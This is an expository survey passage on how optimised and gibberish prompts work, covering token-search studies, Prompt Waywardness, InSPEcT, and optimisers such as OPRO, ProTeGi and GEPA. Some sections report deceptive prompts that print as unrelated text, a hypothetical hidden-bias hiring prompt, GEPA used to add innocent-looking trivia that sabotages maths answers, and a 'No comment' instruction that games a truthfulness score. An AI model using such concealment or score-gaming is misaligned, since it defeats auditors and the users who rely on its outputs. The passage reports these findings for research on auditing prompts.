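Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, came to a more mixed conclusion. They took sentence fragments from Wikipedia and let Pythia-6.9B continue each one, always choosing the most probable next token. Then they used a variant of GCG to search for a ten-token prompt that produced exactly the same continuation, and discarded the searches that failed. This left 208 triples, each made up of an original fragment, the prompt found by the search and their shared continuation. The fragments averaged 39 tokens and the continuations 8. These are twins in a weaker sense than in the earlier work, since the two prompts only have to produce the same single continuation.

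To see which tokens were necessary to produce the continuation, Rakotonirina and colleagues deleted tokens one by one for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73.2% of the prompts, which lost an average of 2.6 of their ten tokens. Across all prompts, the average was about 1.9 tokens, or a fifth of the prompt. The deleted tokens are probably there because the search has to fill ten slots even when fewer tokens would be enough. Digits, punctuation, bits of code and unusual characters made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of those that remained.

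One prompt, for example, produced the sentence "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The tokens "proper", "SP", "184" and "Mat" could be removed, but "critics" and the opening quotation mark at the end of the prompt were needed.

The last token could hardly ever be deleted. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the searched prompts never occur in the Pile, Pythia's training data. But the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token is about as common there as pairs in ordinary text. For example, a prompt ending in "Somerset where" led to "he was arrested and imprisoned in the Tower of London", and one ending in "deep intuitive" led to "understanding of the human condition".

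The two tests measure different things, so these results need not contradict the finding that even the odd tokens matter. A token may influence the model even if this continuation doesn't need it. If deleting it lowers the probability of the top token from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still picks that top token, so the continuation stays the same while the divergence goes up. Replacing a token with the unknown-word token may also disrupt the model more than deleting it.

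Rakotonirina and colleagues then replaced each token in the shortened prompts with each of 10,000 common ones. For 76.4% of the tokens, at least one substitute left the continuation unchanged. The average token had 303 such substitutes, but the median was 15, so a minority of tokens have a great many. They call these tokens fillers, which can be replaced with almost anything but not removed. Tokens with few substitutes are keywords, and their substitutes tend to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". The last token could almost never be replaced without disrupting the continuation.

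Some token replacements work like edits to an English sentence. In one unreadable prompt, changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" changed the output from "the largest city in Arizona" to the largest city in Canada. But this tendency is weak overall. When a replacement changed exactly one word of the output, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

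Shuffling a prompt's tokens almost always destroyed the continuation, even with the last token held in place. The earlier tokens therefore don't behave like an unordered bag of keywords, contrary to what Rakotonirina and colleagues had expected. One likely reason is that shuffling breaks up words made of several tokens.

They also ran the same tests on the original Wikipedia fragments, for comparison with the gibberish. On average, 61% of the tokens in an English fragment could be removed without changing the continuation, often leaving something like a telegram. The model continued one fragment, about an appeal "to the Government for additional funding, a third", with "of which would come from the Treasury". The continuation stayed the same without "the Government for", although a reader would naturally assume that "Government" led to "Treasury". Earlier words in the fragment may have supplied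 the context. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) put this tolerance to practical use by cutting tokens from prompts made of worked examples until the text was no longer natural language. The shortened prompts performed as well as those from earlier optimisation methods.

Models therefore seem not to need much of the grammar in English prompts either, and a search that isn't required to produce grammatical text can leave it out. This explains the success of gibberish prompts better than the idea of a secret code does, but it doesn't explain why particular fillers have to be there.

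The pattern was similar in four of the five other models that Rakotonirina and colleagues tested.

| Model | Searched prompts | Share with a deletable token | Average tokens deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,473 | 60% | 1.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 208 | 73% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-12B | 129 | 86% | 2.9 |
| OLMo-1B | 500 | 60% | 1.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 115 | 60% | 1.2 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 104 | 27% | 0.4 |

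The exception is the only model in the group trained to follow instructions, so it is the most similar to the chatbots people use. Its searched prompts contained very little padding, although its English fragments could lose about as many tokens as those of the other models. With only one such model and 104 prompts, it is hard to tell whether instruction training caused the difference.

### Recognising a keyword and predicting the output

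Rakotonirina and colleagues also asked whether people can tell which tokens matter. The four authors marked each token in the prompts for Pythia-6.9B as important or not. The tokens they marked as important had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others, so their intuitions did track which tokens mattered to the model. On a sample of 50 tokens, all four agreed 63% of the time and at least three agreed 90%, compared with 12.5% and 62.5% if each had marked tokens by coin toss.

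They conclude from this that gibberish prompts are not entirely opaque. That seems right, but the raters could see the continuation, and someone who knows that the output is "attack the body's own tissues" can easily pick out "autoimmune". The raters had also designed the study and knew about keywords and fillers, so other people might do worse.

It is harder for an auditor to predict what a prompt will do before anyone runs it. A fair test of whether people can do this would show them only the prompt and ask them to write the continuation, or to pick it out from several on related topics. The ratings can't replace this test, because a person can identify the important words in a prompt without being able to predict the continuation.

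The examples suggest how such a test might go. One prompt contains "chapel" and "wide" and ends in "Rosadian", a fragment that looks like a place name. A reader might well guess that the output will be about a church, but it was "marble floor is the largest in the world", and nothing in the prompt suggests marble or a record. With the "Somerset where" prompt, which also contains "throne", a reader could expect English royal history and a new clause, but not an arrest. A reader can infer the topic from the keywords and the grammar from the last token, but the claim comes largely from the model's weights. This might be enough for the auditor to flag a prompt about explosives, but not to predict whether the model will give instructions or a warning.

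### Whether better prompts are clearer

In an earlier paper from the same group, *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic. They used AutoPrompt to find prompts for 41 types of fact in six training set-ups. Three used a single model, and three used one model to shortlist tokens and another to choose among them. For each set-up, they measured how much closer in meaning the prompts were to the hand-written template for the same type of fact than to templates for other types. This score correlated at above 0.9 with the prompts' accuracy on the model that had shortlisted the tokens. They suggest that if this result held more widely, very good prompts would also be easier to understand, and gibberish would be harder to use for attacks.

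However, the correlation appears to rest on only six points, one per set-up. The published figures give a correlation of 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.99, and the six set-ups are not independent because they share models. Most of the correlation comes from BERT, whose prompts have the highest accuracy and the clearest meaning, and GPT-2, whose prompts are at or near the bottom on both. The correlation doesn't show that the more accurate of two prompts for the same fact and model will be easier to understand.

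The prompts that worked on more models were not clearer either. Prompts generated with BERT produced the right answer 50.1% of the time on BERT itself, 32.3% on the largest T5 model in the study and 4.7% on the smallest GPT-2. Their average over 15 models was 26.9%, the same as always giving the most common answer for each type of fact, though this average includes GPT-2 models that score below 20% even with prompts generated for them. Using T5 to choose among the tokens BERT shortlisted raised the average to 29.5%. The resulting prompts contained more real English words, but their meaning was further from the hand-written templates.

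In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023) measured how changes to AutoPrompt's prompts affect their accuracy. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. On the CommitmentBank dataset, ten-token prompts for RoBERTa-large had an accuracy of 68.3%. Shuffling the tokens reduced this to 54.2%, while deleting a single token reduced accuracy by 3 to 9 points, depending on the token's position. On MNLI, another dataset for the same task, the same prompts scored 36.1%, where guessing would give about 33%. Prompts trained on MNLI scored only slightly higher there, at 37.7%.

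This study's comparison with a hand-written prompt provides little evidence about whether readable text is more robust than gibberish. Shuffling the hand-written prompt only lowered its accuracy from 95.1% to 92.7%, but that prompt consisted of three punctuation marks (a question mark, a vertical bar and a comma), and Ishibashi and colleagues retrained the whole model to go with it, while AutoPrompt left the model unchanged. The retrained model still reached 94.6% without any of the three marks, because it had learned the task in its weights and barely needed a prompt.

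When annotators rewrote sentences so that the correct answer flipped, for instance by changing "only had daughters" to "had a boy", the retrained model lost 54 points and AutoPrompt lost 12. Both ended up at about 42%, so AutoPrompt's smaller loss mostly reflects its lower starting point.

### Continuous prompts that spell out the wrong task

Patel and colleagues replaced the vectors of ordinary trained prompts with their nearest tokens. The resulting text was gibberish, and feeding it back to the model lost the entire gain in performance. An auditor would at least notice that something was wrong with such text. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the text can also be fluent and have nothing to do with what the prompt does.

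They chose a target text t₁, …, t_L with no connection to the task and trained a continuous prompt p₁, …, p_L of the same length to minimise

task loss(p) + γ · (1/L) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − E(tᵢ)‖²

where E(tᵢ) is the embedding of the i-th target token. The first term makes the prompt good at the task, and the second keeps each vector close to its target token. With γ at zero, this is ordinary prompt tuning. Khashabi and colleagues mostly set γ to 0.01 and started the training at the target text itself.

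The model was the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The 62 target texts comprised 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random passages from the Pile. The table shows average accuracy with and without the second term, and how much the printout overlapped with the target text.

| Task | Ordinary continuous prompt | Prompt tied to irrelevant text | Overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
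| Film reviews, five labels | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One of these prompts sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy but printed out as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another printed out as a line of computer code and rated film reviews about as well as an ordinary continuous prompt. Tying the prompts to accurate descriptions of the task worked no better than tying them to irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by 1.6% on average with the accurate descriptions and by about 1.4% with the irrelevant texts.

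Khashabi and colleagues explain this in two steps. First, every token's embedding is surrounded by a region of points that are closer to it than to any other token's embedding, and all of them print as that token, so infinitely many continuous prompts share each printout. Second, a deep network can turn small differences in its input into large differences in its output, so even a narrow region can contain good prompts for many different tasks. The experiments fit this account. The loss of accuracy on film reviews shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, and the method worked badly with only four vectors, which left little room to solve the task while still printing as the chosen text.

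When prompts missed their target text by a word or two, the stray words often belonged to the real task. In a prompt for rating films, a sentence about "passive sheep" came out as "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is one of the task's labels. The same word appeared in the middle of the computer code. The printout can therefore reveal a little about the task, but the second term can remove these clues with almost no loss of accuracy.

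The result shows that misleading prompts exist, not that ordinary training produces them. Their existence is still a problem for auditing. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a continuous prompt for ranking job applicants and offers the printout as evidence that it is harmless, while the prompt discriminates against a minority. Distance to the nearest tokens, one of Patel and colleagues' measures of faithfulness, wouldn't catch this, because the training that produces the misleading prompt keeps that distance small. The customer would have to run the model on both the printed text and the vectors and compare the outputs. This particular deception is impossible with a discrete prompt.

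### Descriptions from the model's internal representations

Khashabi and colleagues left open whether there is a better way to put continuous prompts into words. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, use the model itself for this, with a method called InSPEcT. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the continuous prompt and save the vectors that one of its layers computes for each position.
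2. Start a second run on a text that lists a few descriptions of unrelated tasks, such as sorting email into spam and not spam, followed by a row of placeholders.
3. At a chosen layer, overwrite the placeholders' vectors with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue the text. If the saved vectors carry information about the task, the continuation should be a description of it in the style of the others.

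Ramati and colleagues trained prompts of 7 to 56 vectors for the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the same five tasks as Khashabi and colleagues. They scored each description by the share of the task's labels it mentions and by its word overlap with reference descriptions, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The best descriptions mentioned every label and had an overlap of 0.8 to 0.9. One correctly described the film review task as "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative".

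These are the best cases, not averages. Other descriptions from the same experiments include "anarchy Is this a good or bad thing?", and some for news topics list entertainment and politics, which are not among the labels. Ramati and colleagues also left the question-type task out of the results because both accuracy and the quality of the descriptions were low. On the four remaining tasks, descriptions generally improved as the prompts became more accurate and longer. This is evidence that the descriptions reflect something in the vectors, since a model that was only imitating the listed examples would do equally well with a badly trained prompt. But part of what they reflect may just be the answer words, since a prompt trained to make the model answer "positive" or "negative" could encode those two words without describing the task.

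The descriptions can also be incomplete. For the task with five labels, from "terrible" to "great", many of them mention only good, bad and neutral. Ramati and colleagues suggest that the prompts may not capture the full range, and the model often confused neighbouring labels when using them. But it still labelled 55% of the "great" reviews correctly, so the prompts had an effect that the descriptions left out.

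InSPEcT may be more useful for finding shortcuts. In SNLI, a dataset for the same kind of task that Ishibashi and colleagues used, certain words are known to occur with certain labels more often than they should. Ramati and colleagues trained ten prompts on SNLI and used InSPEcT to ask for the features behind each label. Words with a known bias appeared more often in the answers as training went on. The model tended to overpredict a label when a word biased toward it appeared in the answers, but on average not when the word was absent. This is a correlation, and Ramati and colleagues list the lack of a causal test as a limitation. They also trained their prompts in the ordinary way, so it is unknown whether InSPEcT would work on a prompt built to mislead.

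A stricter test of a description is to use it as a prompt. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a separate model to translate continuous prompts into English, then tested the translations as prompts. They beat the baselines and kept 32% of the original prompts' performance on average. The translations are therefore relevant to the task, but most of what made the continuous prompts effective is either missing from them or doesn't work as text.

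A description of a continuous prompt may perform well even if the prompt's vectors contributed little to it. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) deals with models that find objects in images. Asking such a model directly about its continuous prompt usually gave the token that training had started from, a blank space. Having the model describe the objects in images while the continuous prompt was active, and then summarise the descriptions into a text prompt, worked better. This text scored 12.5 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, as good as the strongest method that searches for text prompts directly. But the same procedure without the continuous prompt scored 12.2, so the vectors added only 0.3 points. They added more where the model was initially weak, such as 4.1 points on aerial images.

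## How language models write and revise prompts

Token search can return any string of tokens, so it needs a fluency penalty or a good starting draft to produce anything close to English. A prompt optimiser instead asks a language model for candidates, with a request such as "write a better instruction for this task", and scores them. This method needs no gradients, so it works on commercial models through a text interface.

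### Why the candidates are fluent

Nando Tezoh and colleagues had to add the prior P(q) to the objective of token search to favour readable prompts. A prompt optimiser already applies a prior when it samples candidates from a writing model. Given a request m, it draws each candidate prompt q from P(q | m), the model's probability for q as a continuation of m, and the score only ranks the candidates drawn. Suppose the writing model gives a ten-token string of gibberish an average probability of about 1 in 10,000 per token. The chance that the string appears among 50 candidates is then at most about 50 × 10⁻⁴⁰, so the optimiser will almost certainly never test it, even if it would beat every English candidate on the task.

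RLPrompt also used a language model to write prompts, but the prompts were still gibberish because training changed the model to produce whatever scored well. Prompt optimisers usually keep the writing model's weights fixed and change only the request it is given.

Even when a prompt is fluent, its score is hard to predict from its wording. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, tried several openings for the answers of PaLM 2-L, a Google model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy was 71.8% with "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together.", but only 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which combines the two. A prompt optimiser therefore still has to test individual wordings, as token search does.

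### The common loop

Most prompt optimisers repeat the same four steps:

1. Propose: a language model writes one or more candidate prompts.
2. Run: the task model works through some training examples with each candidate.
3. Score: a program compares the outputs with the correct answers, or rates them in some other way.
4. Select: the optimiser keeps some candidates and uses them to build the next request.

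The engineer in the entrapment project went through the same cycle by hand. The request in step 1 is itself a prompt, which researchers call a meta-prompt. A person usually writes its fixed parts, and the main designs differ in what else the meta-prompt includes.

### Showing the model examples

The Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) of Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, gives a language model a few inputs with their correct outputs and has it infer the instruction. In "forward" mode, the instruction comes at the end of the text, so an ordinary language model can write it by continuing the text. In "reverse" mode, a model that can fill gaps writes the instruction wherever it belongs, such as at the beginning.

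By default, APE generates 50 candidate instructions. It scores all of them on a small part of the training data, drops the weak ones and uses more computation to score the rest. Zhou and colleagues also tried a version with more rounds, in which the model writes variations on the best instructions so far. The candidates improved on average, but the best one tended to stay the same, so the default is a single round.

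The best-known prompt from APE is an opening for answers to reasoning problems. It begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and adds that the purpose is to make sure the answer is right. Compared with the shorter "Let's think step by step," it improved accuracy slightly on one model and lowered it on another, even though the extra words sound helpful. On InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, the longer opening scored 43.0% on GSM8K and the shorter one 40.7%. When Yang and colleagues gave both to PaLM 2-L, the longer one scored 58.8% and the shorter one 71.8%.

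### Showing the model past scores

APE never gives its writing model the scores of its candidates. In OPRO, the method of Yang and colleagues, the meta-prompt contains the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, along with three examples of the task. The writing model uses these to generate new instructions intended to score higher, eight per step for up to 200 steps. The best instructions come last in the list, an order that worked better than the reverse, possibly because text near the end has more influence on the model.

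One run on GSM8K went like this:

| Step | Instruction | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Let's solve the problem | 60.5% |
| 2 | Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together. | 63.2% |
| 4 | Let's break it down! | 71.3% |
| 5 | Let's calculate our way to the solution! | 73.9% |
| 6 | Let's do the math! | 78.2% |
| 107 | Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2% |

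Every prompt in the list is easy to read, but the list doesn't show why "Let's do the math!" should score almost 18 points higher than "Let's solve the problem". The model that writes the prompts has no explanation either, because it is given the scores without any account of what went wrong.

Yang and colleagues showed on a simpler problem that models can use such a list. They gave models pairs of numbers and the value of each pair, without the formula that produced the values, and asked for a pair with a lower value. When (8, 7), (8, 6) and (8, 5) had falling values, GPT-4 was the most likely of the three models to try (8, 4). Instructions have no such obvious next step, so when writing prompts the model may do little more than imitate the style of the high-scoring ones. The short, cheerful sentences in the run above are consistent with this.

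High-scoring instructions can also include material that seems to have no purpose. With another Google model, text-bison, as the task model, OPRO's instruction at step 29 had a training accuracy of 70.1%. The instruction is a chatty first-person paragraph whose imaginary speaker "may or may not use some helpful diagrams". The optimiser scores each instruction as a whole, so a useless sentence can remain alongside useful ones, as padding can in gibberish prompts. The remark about diagrams may still have some effect, which one could test by deleting it and scoring the instruction again.

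### Criticising the failures

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, had the model explain the failures before it rewrote anything. Their method, ProTeGi, starts from a short prompt that an engineer wrote in one quick pass. Each step works as follows:

1. Run the prompt on 64 training examples and sort some of the errors into groups of four.
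2. Give the model the prompt and one group of errors, and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have led to them.
3. For each reason, have the model rewrite the prompt to fix that problem.
4. Have it paraphrase each rewrite twice, and keep a random eight of the resulting candidates.
5. Select the best four candidates overall for the next step.

ProTeGi does this for each of the four prompts it currently holds, so it has up to 32 new candidates to compare. To save computation, it spends more runs on the promising ones. At time t, it tests the candidate p with the highest value of

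Q(p) + c · √(ln t / N(p))

where Q(p) is the candidate's average score so far, N(p) is the number of examples it has run on, and c is a constant. The second term is large for candidates with few runs, so one bad result at the start doesn't eliminate a good prompt.

Pryzant and colleagues call the written criticism a "gradient" because it indicates the direction in which the prompt is wrong. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) disputes the comparison. Examples from Pryzant and colleagues show how loosely a rewrite can follow from a failure. In one, a model prompted to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules, had missed a message that asked about child grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreak attacks. The rewritten prompt instructed the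 model to detect messages about child grooming, which is a different task.

Another prompt was for judging political statements, with "Yes" for a lie and "No" otherwise. The criticism was that it ignored the speaker's possible bias. The rewrite mentions bias but also reverses the labels, so that "Yes" means a true statement and "No" a false one. Anyone who compared the two versions would notice the reversal. It would probably also lower the prompt's score, unless the two worked examples in the prompt influenced the model more than the instruction did.

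ProTeGi's test performance peaked on all four datasets after about three of its six optimization steps. Pryzant and colleagues suggest that the search had begun to overfit the training data or had got stuck.

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, 2024) extended written criticism to systems with several parts. As *TextualVerifier* (2025) describes it, TextGrad treats such a system as a graph whose nodes are pieces of text and whose edges record which text depends on which. A language model criticises the final output, then uses that criticism to criticise the texts that went into it, and so on back to the prompts. Suppose a chatbot summarises a document, answers a question from the summary and gets a date wrong. The model criticises the answer for the wrong date and the summary for leaving the date out, and the revised summarising prompt includes an instruction to keep dates. *LLM-AutoDiff* (2025) extends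 the method to systems in which some parts, such as a search engine, have no prompt to revise, by passing the criticism through them to the parts that came before.

### Choosing among ready-made parts

MIPROv2, from 2024, chooses instructions and worked examples together. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe how it works and compare their own optimiser with it. In their setup, MIPROv2 first generates 18 candidate instructions and collects 18 sets of worked examples from the system's own successful runs. This gives 18 × 18 = 324 combinations for a single prompt and 324², or about 105,000, for a system with two prompts, which is too many to test.

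MIPROv2 therefore uses a surrogate, a statistical model that estimates the score with little computation, and updates it after every test. This surrogate, a tree-structured Parzen estimator, divides the combinations tested so far into better and worse groups and favours options that are more common in the better group. If instruction 7 appears in 4 of the 10 better combinations and 2 of the 20 worse ones, its frequencies are 0.4 and 0.1. The ratio is 4, so MIPROv2 will try it often.

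The scores determine which pieces to combine, but the language model doesn't rewrite a piece in response to a failure. Readers can therefore examine only the pieces and the scores of their combinations, since the model writes no criticism.

### GEPA

Agrawal and colleagues' optimiser, GEPA, combines written criticism with a different rule for deciding which prompt to revise next. (The name is short for Genetic-Pareto.) It outscored MIPROv2 and TextGrad in their tests. The system can have one prompt or several, and GEPA divides the data into training examples, which it uses for feedback, and validation examples, which it uses only for selection. It keeps a pool of candidates, each of which is a full set of prompts for the system, and repeats these steps until it has used up its budget of rollouts:

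1. Choose a candidate from the pool, by the rule in the next part.
2. Choose one of its prompts to revise, taking each in turn.
3. Run the system on three training examples and save the trace, meaning the inputs, outputs, reasoning and tool calls.
4. Score each result and collect any text that the scoring produces.
5. Give a language model the current prompt, the traces, the scores and the feedback, and have it write a new prompt.
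6. Run the system with the new prompt on the same three examples, and discard the new prompt unless the average score has risen.
7. If it has risen, run the new candidate on all the validation examples, record each score separately, and add the candidate to the pool with a note of its parent.

At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the validation examples.

Step 4 often gives the reflecting model more than a numerical score. For coding tasks, the feedback can include the compiler's error message. For questions that require several documents, it lists the documents the system failed to find. On PUPA, a task about protecting private information, the feedback only split the score into answer quality and the amount of private information leaked, so the model had to work out the rest from the traces.

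The meta-prompt in step 5 strongly influences the style of the resulting prompts. It instructs the model to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the new prompt, because this information may not be available later. It also instructs the model to include any general strategy that worked. One such revision can turn a one-line prompt into a page of rules.

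GEPA can also create a candidate by merging two others. Suppose a system has one prompt for rewriting queries and another for rewriting answers. One descendant of the original system has an improved first prompt and the original second prompt, and another has the reverse. The merged candidate combines the two improved prompts without any new writing. If the same prompt has changed in both descendants, the merged candidate takes the version from the higher-scoring one. Merging raised the average score slightly with GPT-4.1 mini but lowered it with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Agrawal and colleagues think the merges were badly timed for Qwen.

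### One round of selection

An optimiser that always revises the prompt with the best average score can get stuck on one approach. GEPA instead keeps any candidate prompt that has the best score on at least one validation example, unless another candidate scores at least as well on every example and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form a Pareto front.

This invented example compares three prompts for removing private details from a request, using four test requests. Scores range from 0 to 1.

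| Prompt | Job letter | Medical question | Travel plan | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.650 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.575 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.450 |

A has the best score on the job letter and the medical question, A and B tie for the best score on the travel plan, and C has the best score on the translation. All three are therefore best on at least one task, but GEPA removes B because A dominates it. GEPA keeps C, although its average is lower than B's, because C scores higher than A on the translation.

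GEPA then picks the next prompt to revise at random, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which each prompt is best. A is best on three examples and C on one, so the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. An optimiser that always revised the prompt with the best average score would pick A every time. A small beam search that kept the top two prompts would keep A and B and lose C, the only prompt that handles translations.

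Suppose GEPA picks C, and the reflecting model keeps C's advice on translations and adds rules for the other requests. The new prompt, D, scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, an average of 0.775. D has the highest average, and it dominates C, which drops out. A stays because it still scores higher on the job letter and the travel plan. GEPA would probably not have found D by revising A, since nothing in A's text or results shows how to handle a translation.

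Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B and kept the rest of GEPA the same. The average score was 61.3 with the Pareto rule, 54.9 when GEPA always revised the best candidate and 54.0 with a beam of four, compared with 48.8 for the original prompts. The Pareto rule scored highest on every task. This is good evidence for the rule, although it comes from one small model and the table doesn't report variation between runs. A possible weakness is that one lucky answer among hundreds of validation examples can keep a prompt on the front. Choosing prompts in proportion to their number of wins reduces this problem, because such a prompt will rarely be chosen for revision.

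### How the text changes during a run

GEPA's prompts are much more detailed than OPRO's one-line encouragements. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia articles, the starting prompt for the second search was one sentence that named the input and output fields. The optimised version for GPT-4.1 mini explains that the first search usually finds only one of the topics and that the second should look for what is missing rather than rephrase the question. It also includes a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, which presumably comes from a training example.

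Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, studied these changes more closely, using a simplified version of GEPA with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the model. The tasks were algebra problems whose proofs had to be in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They read the prompts in order and concluded that the text moves from what the model should do to how it should do it, like a human coach's instructions. The final prompts had about twice as many characters as the first ones.

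The first algebra prompt already contained some coaching, such as advice to plan the proof before writing any code. The final version is much more specific, with a seven-step recipe for one kind of problem about algebraic numbers, warnings about Lean commands that fail on complex numbers, and a procedure for theorems that turn out to be false. Pandey and colleagues present the last procedure as having emerged during the run. But a shorter version, under the same heading, also appears in a prompt they describe as handcrafted, so one version probably derives from the other.

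Some of the coaching is unlikely to help. The final prompt recommends searching the Lean library's documentation for current theorem names, but in the published algorithm the model answers in a single call, apparently without a search tool. As with OPRO's diagrams, advice that makes sense to a reader may not contribute to the score.

Pandey and colleagues take the growing length as a sign that models probably need detailed prompts to reason at their best. The experiment can't show this, because it didn't compare long and short prompts with the same content. The procedure's design may also favour growth, because the model that criticises each prompt receives only the problems that the prompt failed on. Those failures are grounds for adding advice, but hardly ever for removing it.

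The scores are also modest evidence that the coaching helps. On DeepSeek-V3.2, accuracy rose from 91.7% to 100% in algebra and from 88.9% to 94.4% on GPQA. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/36, so these gains probably amount to three more problems solved in algebra and two more on GPQA. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the final prompts scored the same as the first ones on both tasks. Pandey and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and conclude that much of what the optimiser finds is specific to the model.

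### What a person can inspect

An auditor can read the history of a prompt from one of these optimisers if someone has saved it, though its length varies a lot. A full OPRO run generates 1,600 instructions. GEPA keeps far fewer, because it has to run every prompt that enters the pool on all the validation examples. On HotpotQA with Qwen3 8B, a budget of about 6,900 rollouts and 300 validation examples left room for about 21 accepted revisions, which one person could read in an afternoon.

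Reading the edits can reveal problems that a human editor would fix but that don't lower the score. For PUPA, Agrawal and colleagues published the prompts from successive stages of a run. The last one is supposed to keep personal information away from an outside model, but it illustrates the rule with a person's full name, a place and the name of an internal system, all apparently copied from training requests. The prompt goes to a trusted model, so this isn't scored as a leak, but anyone who shares the prompt would also disclose the person's name. One sentence in the prompt also contradicts itself by allowing the names of public figures if the request requires them and then calling for generic descriptions instead.

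Edits can also show that the optimiser has the wrong objective. Zhou and colleagues used APE to find instructions that would make InstructGPT answer more truthfully. One instruction was to answer each question or state "No comment". Such instructions could make the model score very high on truthfulness, since "No comment" is never false, but the answers contained little information. A reader can see this problem in the instruction itself, without running an experiment.

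In other cases a reader can see that an edit is out of place but is unlikely to predict what it will do. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA with the score reversed, to find harmless-looking additions that would make a model worse at competition maths. The resulting prompt keeps the original task and answer format and adds trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini solved 76% of the problems with the original prompt and 10% with this one. With the new prompt, it usually ended its response by copying the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

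When an optimiser records the model's reasons for a revision, those reasons are guesses made before the new prompt is tested. A higher score afterwards is weak support for them, particularly in GEPA, where a revision only needs to score higher than its parent on three examples. Suppose that each prompt solves any example half of the time, independently of the other. A revision that makes no difference then ties with its parent with probability 20/64 and beats it with probability (1 − 20/64)/2, or about 34%. The true rate will differ because real scores often give partial credit and some examples are harder than others, but many revisions may have been accepted by luck. A revision based on a correct diagnosis may also have been discarded by chance.

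The full validation scores are more reliable, but they apply to whole prompts. In the PUPA run, the starting prompt scored 82.26 and the next three published versions scored 90.99, 94.44 and 94.67. The last of these revisions reorganised most of the text and added 0.23 points, which over 111 validation examples is about a quarter of one example's score. The first revision clearly helped, but it added many rules at once, so the scores don't show which ones were responsible. Finding out would require deleting the rules one at a time and rerunning the prompt, which none of these optimisers does as part of its search.

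## How hand-written and optimised prompts compare in controlled tests

An optimiser's long prompt is only useful if it works better than what a competent person would write. Most papers on optimisers instead compare the final prompt with the one the search started from, which is often a single sentence. The reported gains range from more than ten points to none, sometimes for the same optimiser.

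### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both prompts have to run on the same model, which can be hard to guarantee. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, recorded the model name returned with each response from a commercial gateway and found that, during outages, the gateway had sent some requests to a different model without notice. In another case, the same prompt scored 87.3% on GPQA and then 65.0% two days later, apparently because the provider had changed something. Anyone who had tested an old prompt on the first day and a new one on the second would have wrongly attributed the 22-point drop to the new prompt.

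Competing optimisers also need similar rollout budgets, because a search that tries more candidates has more chances to find a good one. The final test must use examples that played no part in choosing the prompt. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) reports a prompt that scored 96.7% on its validation examples but 51.5% on the test set. When a search picks the best of many candidates on a few examples, the winner's score is partly due to luck. Repeating the whole search several times shows how much of a gain is due to luck, whereas rerunning the final prompt only shows how much the model's answers vary.

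The effort behind the hand-written baseline is the condition that papers most often neglect. The gain they report has two parts:

optimised − start = (optimised − hand-written) + (hand-written − start)

Suppose a one-sentence prompt scores 40%, a prompt that an engineer writes in an hour scores 55%, and the optimiser's prompt scores 60%. A paper that leaves out the engineer's prompt reports a gain of 20 points, although only 5 of them required an optimiser. Some researchers choose a minimal starting prompt on purpose. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, began every search with "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." They wanted to see how much each optimiser could improve the same prompt, not whether it could beat the best hand-written one.

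### GEPA's own results

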